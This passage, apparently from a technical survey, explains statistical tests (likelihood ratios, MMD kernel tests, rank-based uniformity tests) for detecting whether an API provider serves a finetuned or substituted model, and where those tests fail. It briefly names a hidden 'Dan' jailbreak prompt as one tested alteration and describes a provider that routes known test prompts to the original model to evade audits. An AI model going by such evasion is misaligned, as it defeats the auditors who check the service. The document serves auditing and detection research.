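An auditor who had the 500 training records could finetune a copy of the original model on them and use this replica in place of $Q$. The replica wouldn't match the provider's model exactly, because the auditor would have to guess the learning rate and the number of passes. But the auditor could use it to compute an approximate likelihood ratio for every response and to find which prompts the training affects most.

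The choice of prompts alone can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose the training raised the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.80 on one of twenty prompts and left the other nineteen unchanged. An auditor with a replica would send only that prompt and need about 42 answers. Without a replica, the auditor must send all twenty and divide the 5% false-alarm rate among twenty tests, which requires about 83 answers per prompt, or 1,660 in all.

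The form of the shift is unknown too. Instead of one alternative $Q$, the test has to respond to any distribution that differs from $P$, and the price rises with the number of possible answers. According to Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, the number of samples that guarantees detection of any shift with total variation $\epsilon$ grows as

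$$n\propto\frac{\sqrt d}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of possible answers. Moving from two answers to Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens multiplies the need by 128. This is the worst case, in which the original spreads its probability evenly. When a few tokens hold most of the probability, as they usually do in an instruct model, the price is much lower.

For whole responses, $\sqrt d$ queries is far too many, since the auditor may never see the same response twice. A practical test therefore reduces each response to something simpler, and any such reduction loses some differences. Gao and colleagues accept this loss in their preferred test, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. The test could miss certain shifts however many samples it had, but with few samples it is far more powerful than tests that would eventually detect any difference.

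Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit on how widely any single test can spread its power. Take a sample just large enough for a one-sided Neyman-Pearson test to reach 80% power against one known shift. Now consider $M$ shifts of the same size that are unrelated, in the sense that their log-likelihood ratios are uncorrelated when the original is answering. If $m$ is a test's lowest power against any of them and $\alpha$ its false-alarm rate, then

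$$M(m-\alpha)^2\le\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{A}-1\right)$$

where $A$, the squared size of each shift relative to the noise, is 6.18 here. At $\alpha=0.05$ the right-hand side is about 23. The bound leaves room for 80% power against as many as 40 unrelated shifts at once. With 1,000 of them, every possible test has a power of 20% or less against at least one. Janssen worked with continuous measurements, but in large samples the token counts of slightly different models follow the same Gaussian approximation. The probabilities of 32,768 tokens can shift in 32,767 independent directions, even before the second token of a response.

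More queries do not always make up for testing for a shift in the wrong direction. When the older Qwen release came from a third-party host and answered 10% of requests, the *API-TAIL* test had a power of 0.69 at 200 requests and 0.93 at 400, using longer responses and default settings. When the same release came from its developer's own platform, the power was zero at both request counts.

Fortunately, finetuning doesn't shift probabilities in arbitrary directions. After instruction tuning, the changes fall disproportionately on opening words and matters of style, so a test aimed at them should have more power than the worst case suggests. Another approach is to draw up a list of suspects. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask each candidate model in advance to choose between a few letters, numbers or colours, and record how often it picks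 each. For candidate $k$ with distribution $R_k$ and a routing fraction $\pi$, they compute the log-likelihood of the audited answers,

$$\sum_i\log\big[(1-\pi)P(y_i\mid x_i)+\pi R_k(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

and choose the $k$ and $\pi$ that make it largest. In simulations built from real answers, this identified the substitute and estimated its share accurately. An auditor could put public finetunes of the original on the list, but not a private one trained on unknown data.

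Without a candidate for the substitute model, a single yes-or-no prompt cannot determine the fraction of requests routed to it. A "yes" rate of 0.61 could mean that a tenth of requests go to a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time, or that every request goes to a model that answers "yes" 61% of the time. Zhang and colleagues can still give a lower bound on the fraction by assuming that every response from the unknown model reveals the substitution. In their tests, leaving the true substitute off the list of candidates reduced average power only from 0.85 to 0.78.

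### When the weights change only slightly

These calculations start from a shift in probabilities, but finetuning acts on the weights. Chauvin and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on token-efficient change detection, connect the two for small changes. Suppose that training moves the weights a distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $h$, a vector of length 1. The auditor sends one prompt $n$ times and looks only at the first token of each response. The best possible test then has a power of approximately

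$$\Phi\big(\epsilon\sqrt n\;\mathrm{SNR}(h)-z_\alpha\big),\qquad \mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=h^{\top}J_p^{\top}F^{-1}J_p\,h$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The matrix $J_p$ records how much each token's probability changes when each weight changes slightly, so $J_p h$ is the signal, the shift in probabilities per unit of movement. The noise is the randomness of sampling. $F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ is the covariance of a single draw, calculated without the last token in the vocabulary, whose probability follows from the rest. Dividing by it gives more weight to a change of one percentage point in a rare token than in a common one, because the count of a rare token varies less by chance.

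Solving for $n$ brings back the inverse-square rule:

$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)}$$

In the yes-or-no example, the shift $\epsilon J_p h$ is 0.10 and $F$ is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. The formula gives 148 answers for a one-sided test, close to the 142 from the fuller calculation.

Chauvin and colleagues also rewrite the ratio in terms of logits, which makes the roles of prompt and temperature visible:

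$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J(x)^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J(x)\,h$$

$J(x)$ is again the matrix of the logits' sensitivities to the weights, and $p$ now covers the whole vocabulary. The expression is the variance of the logit change over tokens drawn from the original model, multiplied by $1/T^2$. If training raised every logit by the same amount, the variance would be zero and the change would be undetectable.

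A prompt therefore works best when finetuning moves the logits unequally and the original model spreads its probability across several tokens. With two possible tokens, the variance is the squared change in the gap between their logits, multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the original model's probability for one of them. That factor is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has 99% of the probability, so the same change in the logit gap takes about 25 times as many answers to detect in the second case.

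Lowering the temperature increases $1/T^2$, but it also moves the original model's probabilities for the two tokens further from 50/50. The table shows how many answers are needed to detect a 0.02 change in the gap between the two tokens' logits, using a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

| Temperature | Logits 2 and 1 | Equal logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79,000 | 62,000 |
| 0.5 | 37,000 | 15,500 |
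| 0.2 | 93,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 million | 620 |

Lowering the temperature $T$ reduces the number of queries needed, but only up to a point unless two tokens tie for most likely. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as $T$ approaches zero, SNR goes to zero with a single leading token and to infinity with a tie, for almost every direction $h$. They call prompts with such ties border inputs and base a test on them.

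The theorem applies in the limit where $n$ grows and the weight change shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. It assumes independent draws and covers only the first token. Because it describes the best test for a known shift, it gives only a lower bound on the number of queries needed by an auditor who doesn't know $h$. Without the training data, the auditor can't calculate SNR for the actual finetune, but they can still look for prompts where the first token is uncertain and, if the service permits it, set the temperature.

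### What more queries cannot settle

No finite number of answers can prove that two models are equal. If exactly 60% of 18,800 answers are "yes", the 95% confidence interval is ±0.7 percentage points. If the base model's true rate is 60%, a finetuned model that answers "yes" 65% of the time could be handling a tenth of the requests, since that would raise the overall rate by only 0.5 points. Even if every response from the finetuned model were recognizable, 300 queries without one would only rule out, with 95% confidence, that it handles more than about 1% of requests.

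Repeating queries also does not reveal changes in how the model responds to prompts that the auditor never sends. The training should still leave some trace in the responses to the prompts that the auditor does send, but finding it may take millions of queries. A provider can also exploit this limit. Cai and colleagues describe one that recognises well-known test prompts and sends them to the original model, while sending all other prompts to the substitute.

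Very large samples can reveal differences that have nothing to do with finetuning. With a million answers, a two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 0.14 percentage points, which no user would notice and which a change of hardware could cause. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open-weight model, they could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and differences in the low-level code.

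The auditor can instead test whether the distance from the original exceeds some tolerance. Balakrishnan and Wasserman call this an imprecise null hypothesis, and say that choosing a rejection threshold that isn't overly cautious is an open problem. A simpler remedy is to report an estimate of the distance next to the p-value, as Gao and colleagues do. The auditor has to decide how large a distance should count as a modification before seeing the data.

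## Comparing two collections of responses

An auditor who gets only text from a service can still compare it with text from the original model. Gao and colleagues designed their model equality test for this situation. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and samples several responses to each from both models, using the same sampling settings. If the two output distributions are equal, a response from one model should be as similar, on average, to a response from the other model as to another response from the same model.

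### The maximum mean discrepancy

To measure resemblance, Gao and colleagues use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, from a general statistical test that Arthur Gretton and colleagues published in 2012. The first step is to describe each response $y$ by a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, called its features. These could be its length, say, or whether it contains a certain word. Averaging the features over all the responses a model might give produces a single point for each model. The MMD is the squared distance between the two points:

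$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\phi(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[\phi(y')]\,\big\|^2$$

(Many papers use the name for the square root of this quantity.)

The auditor never has to write out the features. Expanding the square leaves only products of the form $\phi(y)\cdot\phi(y')$, and a function $k(y,y')$ that computes this product directly is called a *kernel*. It works as a similarity score for two responses. With $N$ responses $y_i$ from the original and $N$ responses $y'_i$ from the audited model, the estimate is

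$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\Big[\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}k(y'_i,y'_j)\Big]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y'_j)$$

The estimate is the average similarity within the first collection, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. The averages within each collection leave out comparisons of a response with itself, which would always match perfectly. If the models are the same, the estimate is zero on average, and individual estimates are often slightly negative. Two responses to different prompts get a similarity of zero, so only comparisons between responses to the same prompt affect the result.

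Gao and colleagues tried several kernels and preferred the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_t=y'_t\}$$

If one response is shorter than $L$ tokens, they pad it with a special token. For this kernel, the features of a response simply record which token it has at each position. Their averages are the frequencies of the tokens at each position, so the MMD for a single prompt comes to

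$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\big(P_t(v)-Q_t(v)\big)^2$$

where $P_t(v)$ is the share of the original's responses with token $v$ at position $t$, and $Q_t(v)$ is the same share for the audited model. If finetuning raises the probability of a one-word "yes" from 0.60 to 0.70 and lowers that of "no" to match, the MMD is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$.

When only a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests reach the finetuned model, every difference in frequency is multiplied by $\epsilon$, and the MMD is multiplied by $\epsilon^2$. For two nearly equal distributions, the random error in the estimated MMD is proportional to $1/N$, so the required $N$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, and the inverse-square rule for routing holds for this test too.

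### From the statistic to a p-value

To judge whether an estimate is large, the auditor needs to know what values it takes when the two models are the same. A permutation test is one way to find out. If the models are the same, it makes no difference which of them wrote which response, so the auditor can pool the responses, divide them at random into two new collections, and recalculate the statistic. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a statistic at least as large as the one from the original collections.

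As a small example, suppose the prompt asks for the total cost of some items, and the auditor collects two responses from each model, each cut off after three words. For simplicity, each word is one token.

- Original: "The total is" (A1) and "The total comes" (A2)
- Audited: "Altogether you pay" (B1) and "Altogether you owe" (B2)

A1 and A2 share two tokens, B1 and B2 share two tokens, and no A shares a token with a B. There are three ways to divide the four responses into two pairs:

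| Division | Matches within pairs | Matches between pairs | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 and B1, B2 (the real one) | 2 + 2 | 0 | 4 |
| A1, B1 and A2, B2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| A1, B2 and A2, B1 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The real division gives the largest statistic of the three possible divisions, so the p-value is 1/3. With only two responses from each model, the test can never reject at the 5% level, however different the responses are. With three from each model there are ten divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four there are 35 divisions and the smallest is 0.029, so a rejection requires at least four responses from each model.

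An auditor with a local copy of the original can also draw both collections from it, calculate the statistic, and repeat this many times to see how large the statistic gets by chance. Suppose the original starts with "The total" 95% of the time and "Altogether you" 5% of the time, and the third word never repeats. Two pairs of responses from this model give a statistic of 4 only when one pair has the first opening and the other pair has the second. The probability is $2\times0.95^2\times0.05^2$, or about 0.5%. The same four responses that gave a p-value of 1/3 now give 0.005, because the simulation accounts for how rare the audited model's opening is in the original.

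This advantage matters less in larger collections. Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of their main results, then repeated several experiments with permutations and found similar power. An auditor who lacks the weights and compares a service with its own earlier outputs can use only permutations.

### Why a cruder kernel can work better

The Hamming kernel captures how often each token appears at each position, but not which tokens occur together. Suppose the original model answers "Yes, gladly" or "No, sorry" equally often, while the audited model answers "Yes, sorry" or "No, gladly" equally often. The two models never give the same response, but each word appears in its position half the time in both. The Hamming MMD is therefore exactly zero, and collecting more responses would not reveal the change.

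With some other kernels, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. One is the *one-hot kernel*, which gives a similarity of 1 to identical responses and 0 to all others. Another is the all-substrings kernel, which counts every piece of text that two responses have in common but takes much longer to compute. With enough responses, a test using either kernel would detect any difference between the distributions.

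The one-hot statistic can need a very large number of responses to detect a difference, because it counts only identical responses as matches. Suppose a model chooses evenly between 1.5 tokens at each step, which is a low branching factor. Even then, it has about 640 million possible responses of 50 tokens. An auditor who collects ten responses per prompt from each model, on 25 prompts, has 4,750 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The chance that even one pair is identical is about 1 in 130,000. Without a duplicate, every term in the one-hot statistic is zero, however different the models are. The Hamming kernel instead compares the tokens of each pair at 50 positions, where matches are common, especially near the start.

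Gao and colleagues measured the difference this makes at ten responses per prompt. The figures below are for Llama-3 8B Instruct, with responses of up to 50 tokens. They tried to detect watermarking, which alters the sampling so that the provider can later recognize its own text, and storage of the weights in 4 or 8 bits. Each prompt was either a Wikipedia passage to continue or a function to complete from HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

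| Prompts | Kernel | Power: watermark | Power: 4-bit | Power: 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Hamming | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia | One-hot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| HumanEval | Hamming | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| HumanEval | One-hot | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

On Wikipedia, the one-hot kernel is almost useless. It does much better on code, probably because a short function has fewer plausible completions and the models repeat themselves more often. Exact matching works well when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing AI agents by the tools they choose, uses an exact-match kernel because each question has a short list of possible choices, so repeats are common.

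The Hamming kernel's weakness also appeared in the experiments when the only change was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. Its power rose slowly with the number of responses, while other tests eventually reached full power. Gao and colleagues infer that the two versions differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture. It is less likely to miss instruction finetuning in this way, because a shift in opening words changes the frequencies that the kernel does capture.

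Even then, the kernel can give too little weight to words that were rare or absent before, because it squares the change in each token's frequency without regard to how common the token was. If a finetuned model starts 5% of its responses with a word the original never uses, that word adds only $0.05^2=0.0025$ to the MMD, an eighth of the contribution from the shift between "yes" and "no". Yet the word would appear about 12 times in 250 responses, and an auditor who knew to look for it would need no further evidence. After finding a significant difference, an auditor can at least check the frequencies to see which words caused it.

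### Training on code, testing on Wikipedia

Gao and colleagues also tested whether briefly finetuning a model on one subject detectably changes its answers about another. They finetuned Llama-3 8B Instruct in two ways, each time on 1,000 records, adjusting all the weights at a small learning rate of $10^{-6}$. One pass through the data took 42 updates, or about 24 records per update.

The first dataset contained more examples of the test task. Each test prompt consists of an instruction to continue a paragraph and 100 characters from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. The training passages also came from Wikipedia but did not overlap with the test passages. The second dataset was CodeAlpaca, which pairs programming instructions with answers and is unrelated to the test task.

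They then compared the finetuned checkpoints with the original, using the Hamming kernel on responses of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Each test used 25 Wikipedia prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and they repeated the experiment with ten different sets of prompts.

In Gao and colleagues' results, the test's power was above 50% for every checkpoint, including those trained on the data only once. Power rose sooner and higher after training on Wikipedia passages, as one would expect if similar texts depend more on the same weights. But training on code also changed the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for the test to flag the model more than half the time.

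This is direct evidence that an auditor can detect finetuning without the training data. The prompts came from a neutral source, and the test did not use the fact that the training was about code. It also did not need a list of suspected models or a second copy of the model finetuned on similar records. Gao and colleagues conclude that the effects of full finetuning are hard to confine to one kind of text.

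A power of 50% is still modest. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test is ten times as likely to flag the finetuned model as the original. A pass is much less informative. The finetuned model passes half the time and the original 95% of the time, so one pass only about halves the odds that the model has changed. To rule out finetuning with any confidence, the auditor needs more responses or a more sensitive test.

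### From the experiment to a real audit

The training differed from the running example. It used a single model and adjusted every weight, while a provider may well use LoRA. CodeAlpaca has the form of ordinary instruction data but covers only programming. The Wikipedia records all repeat the same instruction with different passages. Neither is very close to Alpaca's mixture of sums, recipes and advice, and a broader mixture could change the Wikipedia continuations more or less than code did.

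Zhu and colleagues later filled part of this gap by using the kernel test as a baseline on their LoRA models, which were finetuned on either Alpaca or harmful instruction data. They took ten responses to each of ten WildChat prompts and compared them character by character. The test's power grew with the number of passes through the training data but stayed below that of their own method, which uses the original model's token probabilities. The kernel test is weak at detecting very small changes. On a benchmark that includes models finetuned for a single step, Chauvin and colleagues found that its average AUC was only 0.670, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

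The finetuning experiment compared tokens, but many services return only text. Gao and colleagues therefore compared responses character by character in their audit of 31 commercial endpoints. This greatly reduces power, because one longer word near the start shifts every later character out of alignment. For Llama-3 8B Instruct on the Wikipedia prompts, switching from tokens to characters reduced the power to detect 8-bit storage from 0.79 to 0.30, and 4-bit storage from 0.93 to 0.38. Collecting 50 responses per prompt instead of ten raised the power with characters to 0.96 and 1.00, respectively. They did not repeat the finetuning experiment with characters, but its power would probably have dropped too. An auditor could convert the text back into tokens with the original model's public tokenizer, though the result won't always match the tokens the model generated.

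The choice of prompts also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. With the same ten responses per prompt, the test detected 8-bit storage of Llama-3 8B Instruct every time on French or Spanish passages, but only 27% of the time on German, 24% on Russian and 11% on English. A mixture of all five languages gave the 79% in the table. An auditor who doesn't know what the provider trained on would also find it hard to predict which prompts will reveal the finetuning, so a varied set protects against an unlucky choice. Gao and colleagues also found that power increased with the number of prompts when they kept the number of responses per prompt the same.

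The auditor can easily generate extra responses from a local copy of the original model, but this helps only a little. With the audited model's responses fixed at ten per prompt, increasing the original model's responses from ten to 400 per prompt raised the Hamming test's power only slightly. The extra responses make the original's frequencies almost exact, but they don't reduce the error in the audited model's frequencies.

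Because the statistic estimates a distance, an auditor might also use it to identify which model a finetuned copy came from. In the comparisons by Gao and colleagues, models from the same family tended to lie close together, but identifying the exact parent is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) applied the test to 22 models with documented parents and ranked up to 19 candidates for each by their MMD. The true parent came first in only 14 cases. In the other eight, another candidate's text was closer to the finetuned model's than the parent's was, so a large distance from the claimed original doesn't prove that the provider started from a different model.

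The test also does not use the probabilities that a local copy of the original assigns to each response. Gao and colleagues tried several tests that do, comparing how often each response appeared with how often the original should produce it. Since nobody can list every possible response, they had to restrict the calculation to responses that the audited model had given. The best of these tests had more power than their sample-only counterparts when the auditor had fewer than 1,000 responses, but less when there were more. Extra information should never reduce the power of a well-designed test, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the restriction introduced a bias, which they left for later work to correct.

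## Ranking each response under the original model

The kernel test compares responses only with one another. An auditor who runs the original model locally can also measure how typical each response is of that model. The auditor then needs only one response per prompt from the service. Zhu and colleagues based their *rank-based uniformity test* on this idea. They released it in June 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

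If the service runs the original model, its response to a prompt comes from the same distribution as responses sampled from the auditor's own copy. When the auditor ranks all these responses by some score, the service's response is equally likely to have any rank. If the service's responses to many different prompts keep ranking near one end, the two output distributions differ.

### From a response to a percentile

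For each of 100 prompts, the auditor requests one response from the service and generates 100 from a local copy of the original model at the same sampling settings. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and cut responses off at 30 tokens. In total, this takes 100 requests to the service and 10,000 short responses generated locally.

Next, the auditor feeds each response to the original model, which sorts its vocabulary at every position from the most to the least probable token. If $k_t$ is the place in that order of the token at position $t$, the score of a response with $L$ tokens is its *average log-rank*:

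$$s(y,x)=\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log k_t$$

A response made up entirely of the original's first choices scores 0. For two openings from the earlier example, with made-up ranks, the scores would be:

| Response | Ranks under the original | Average log-rank |
|---|---|---|
| "The total comes" | 1, 2, 5 | 0.77 |
| "Altogether you pay" | 40, 3, 2 | 1.83 |

The original scores both its own responses and the service's.

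The auditor then counts how many of the $m=100$ reference responses score lower than the service's response ($a$) and how many score the same ($b$). The percentile is

$$r=\frac{a+U\,b}{m}$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With 92 lower scores and 3 ties, $r$ falls somewhere between 0.92 and 0.95.

Ties are common because a model that samples at a low temperature often repeats a short response. Some prompts have such an obvious answer that the service's response matches all 100 reference responses. The percentile then equals $U$, so the query gives the auditor no information.

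Saad, Freer and colleagues (2019) had already proved, in *A Family of Exact Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions*, that with suitable tie-breaking, a draw from the reference distribution is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places, whatever that distribution is. The auditor therefore knows how the percentiles should be distributed if the service is honest. Using a single random number $U$ for the whole group of ties can put a response anywhere among them. Tossing a separate coin for each tie would not work, because a response that tied with all 100 others would nearly always land near the middle.

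### Testing the percentiles for uniformity

To check whether the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér-von Mises test. The auditor sorts the $n$ percentiles from smallest to largest and compares each with the position it would have if they were evenly spaced:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

For example, five prompts might give percentiles of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99.

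| Percentile | Evenly spaced position | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.490 |
| 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.303 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.063 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.008 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.023, and the last term adds $1/60$, for a statistic of about 1.04. This exceeds the 5% critical value of about 0.46, so the auditor flags the service. All five responses fall in the top fifth of their reference groups, which would happen to an honest service about once in 3,000 audits.

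High percentiles mean that the audited model uses words that are unlikely under the original, as it might after learning another writer's style. Low percentiles mean that its responses are more predictable than the original's, which could happen if training has narrowed its output distribution. The test can detect a shift in either direction.

In the earlier yes-or-no prompt, the original model answers "yes" 60% of the time, so "yes" has rank 1 and "no" has rank 2. With many reference responses, each "yes" gets a random percentile between 0 and 0.6, and each "no" gets one between 0.6 and 1. If a finetuned model answers "yes" 70% of the time, 70% of the percentiles fall below 0.6 instead of 60%. Over 100 such prompts, the statistic averages about 0.49, compared with 0.17 for a service that runs the original. An average of 0.49 is only just above the critical value, so the audit could go either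 way. If the provider sends half the requests to the original, the average drops to 0.25 and the service usually passes.

The number of reference responses matters too. Without ties, the formula for $r$ allows only $m+1$ different percentiles. This is harmless when $m$ is 100. But an auditor who saved computing time by generating only four reference responses would get percentiles of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Over 100 prompts without ties, the statistic could then never fall below 0.52, and the test would flag every honest service. *API-TAIL* avoids this in its version of the test by counting the audited response as one of its own ties:

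$$r=\frac{a+U(b+1)}{m+1}$$

For an honest service, this percentile is exactly uniform for any number of reference responses.

### Why the score uses ranks and logarithms

Zhu and colleagues considered five scores: the log probability of the response, the average rank of its tokens, the average log-rank, the entropy of the original's predictions, and the ratio of log probability to log-rank. In each of 500 trials, they took ten prompts and sampled 50 responses per prompt from the original and 50 from an altered version. They measured how well each score separated the two groups, using the probability that a random response from one model scores higher than a random response from the other. This probability is 0.5 for a score that doesn't separate the groups, and the average log-rank was consistently the furthest from 0.5.

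The logarithm keeps a single strange token from dominating the score. If 29 tokens have rank 1 and the thirtieth has rank 5,000, the average rank is 168, but the average log-rank is only 0.28. Temperature doesn't affect the ranks, since it never changes the order of the tokens. The reference responses still have to be generated at the right temperature, because it affects how often the original produces an unusual token. The drawback of using ranks is that the score doesn't reflect how much probability the original gave each token. A first choice adds nothing to the score whether its probability was 30% or 99%.

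The altered versions in these trials were quantized copies, copies with a hidden jailbreaking prompt, and models on other hardware or from outside providers. None was a finetuned copy. The later finetuning experiment is therefore a fair test of the score, which was not chosen for detecting finetuning, but another score might do better on finetuned models.

### Power averaged over routing fractions

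The published results are easy to misread because Zhu and colleagues do not report power in the usual sense. They let the provider send a share $q$ of requests to the altered model, estimate the test's power $\beta(q)$ at each share from 500 simulated audits, and report the area under the resulting curve:

$$\bar\beta=\int_0^1\beta(q)\,dq$$

They call this the statistical power AUC. It is the test's average power against a provider whose routing fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test that does no better than chance scores 0.05 on this measure, whereas chance on the usual AUC is 0.5.

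The average is usually well below the power at full substitution, when every request goes to the altered model, because it includes small routing fractions that no test of 100 responses could detect reliably. A rough conversion is possible for a one-sided test at the 5% level whose signal grows in proportion to the routing fraction:

| Power at full substitution | Power averaged over routing fractions |
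|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |

A test with an average of 0.37 can still catch four out of five providers who always serve the altered model. The conversion is only approximate for the Cramér-von Mises test, but it helps interpret the values that Zhu and colleagues tabulate for other kinds of change. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in the last column is simpler and measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of log-rank scores.

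| Change to the original | Rank test | Kernel test | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 in 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Mistral with the hidden "Dan" jailbreak prompt | 0.895 | 0.802 | 0.873 |

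By the same conversion, an average of 0.895 means the test has 80% power once about one request in six goes to the altered model. The rank test cannot detect 8-bit storage of Mistral, since 0.049 is its false-alarm rate. The kernel test's 0.090 is no better. When Zhu and colleagues ran the unmodified Mistral on a different graphics card, the kernel test flagged it in 13.8% of audits and the rank test in 5.8%.

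### Finetuning on Alpaca and BeaverTails

The finetuning experiment used the same two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Zhu and colleagues finetuned each on harmless instructions from Alpaca and, separately, on harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset for safety research. Each of the four training sets had 500 records. Training ran for five epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32, which gave about 16 updates per epoch and 80 in all. The learning rate was $10^{-4}$, and the LoRA matrices had rank 64 and a scaling parameter of 16.

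They then audited the finetuned checkpoints using WildChat prompts, a temperature of 0.5, and responses of up to 30 tokens. Each of the three tests could make 100 requests per audit. The rank test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test sent 100 different prompts once each, while the kernel test sent ten prompts ten times each.

The rank test had the highest average power for both models and both datasets, and it detected a change within the first epoch. All three tests improved with further training. Zhu and colleagues show these results only as curves, so they can't be compared precisely with the figures for quantization.

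About 16 updates on 500 records are therefore enough to leave a trace in the model's answers to ordinary user requests, even though the original was already instruction-tuned and the auditor knows nothing about the records. This result is the closest published match to the running example. It extends what Gao and colleagues found after 42 updates to all of a model's weights, although their learning rate was a hundred times lower and the two kinds of training aren't directly comparable.

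Alpaca is a fairly easy case for an audit with WildChat prompts, because both consist largely of everyday requests to an assistant. BeaverTails is a harder test of whether the change spreads, since its subject matter is much narrower. The rank test detected both, but this result is based on average power. It doesn't give the chance of catching a provider who serves a one-epoch finetune to everyone, or to one user in ten. The 500 simulated audits also measure only the variation from sampling prompts and responses. A second training run with different records or a different learning rate might leave a larger or smaller trace.

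The comparison slightly favored the rank test, because the kernel test compared responses character by character, which Gao and colleagues had shown to be much less powerful than comparing tokens. The kernel test could have used tokens too, since the rank test already has to convert the text into the original model's tokens. Some of the rank test's lead may come from this difference. The rest probably comes from its use of the reference model's probabilities and from its greater variety of prompts, since the kernel test needs ten responses to each prompt and so can cover only ten prompts with 100 requests.

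The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a more revealing comparison because it uses the same responses and log-rank scores, and differs only in pooling the raw scores from all prompts. A request for a poem allows many possible openings and leads to high scores, while a request to translate one word leads to low ones. This variation can easily hide a small shift caused by finetuning. The percentile removes it by comparing each response only with other responses to the same prompt. Pooling matters less when the shift is large, which may be why the two tests gave such similar results on the jailbreak prompts.

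### Uniform percentiles do not prove equality

Zhu and colleagues argue that the percentiles are uniform only if the two models have the same output distribution. Their proof requires a score that gives every response a different value, so that two models with the same distribution of scores must also have the same distribution of responses. The average log-rank does not meet this requirement. The sum of the log-ranks is the logarithm of the product of the ranks, so any two responses of the same length whose ranks have the same product get the same score. For example, a two-token response with ranks 2 and 6 scores the same as one with ranks 3 and 4.

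A finetuned model could therefore shift probability between such responses without affecting the test. In the following example, the original model has two possible tokens at each of two positions and always gives the more likely one a probability of 60%.

| Ranks of the two tokens | Average log-rank | Original | Finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1, 2 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
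| 2, 1 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Finetuning moved 24% of the probability, and the finetuned model never gives the third response. But its scores have the same distribution as the original's, so its percentiles are exactly uniform and would not reveal the finetuning, however many queries were made.

Zhu and colleagues recognize that giving every response a different score is generally impractical, so they use a score that separates models well in experiments. An auditor can easily break ties between different responses by alphabetical order and use random numbers only for identical texts. This produces a strict order, in which no two different responses rank equally. Saad and colleagues prove that under such an order, any difference between two distributions makes the ranks non-uniform once there are enough reference samples. But they also warn that power depends heavily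 on the order. Their best order places the responses that became more common at one end and those that became rarer at the other, and an auditor would need to know the finetuned model's distribution to arrange them this way.

Even with a perfect score, the test can also miss finetuning because it combines one percentile from each of 100 prompts, while the proof covers only a single prompt. Suppose finetuning raises the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.70 on half the prompts and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50 on the other half. The combined percentiles are still uniform, even though the response probabilities changed on every prompt, because the excess of low percentiles on the first half exactly cancels the shortage on the second.

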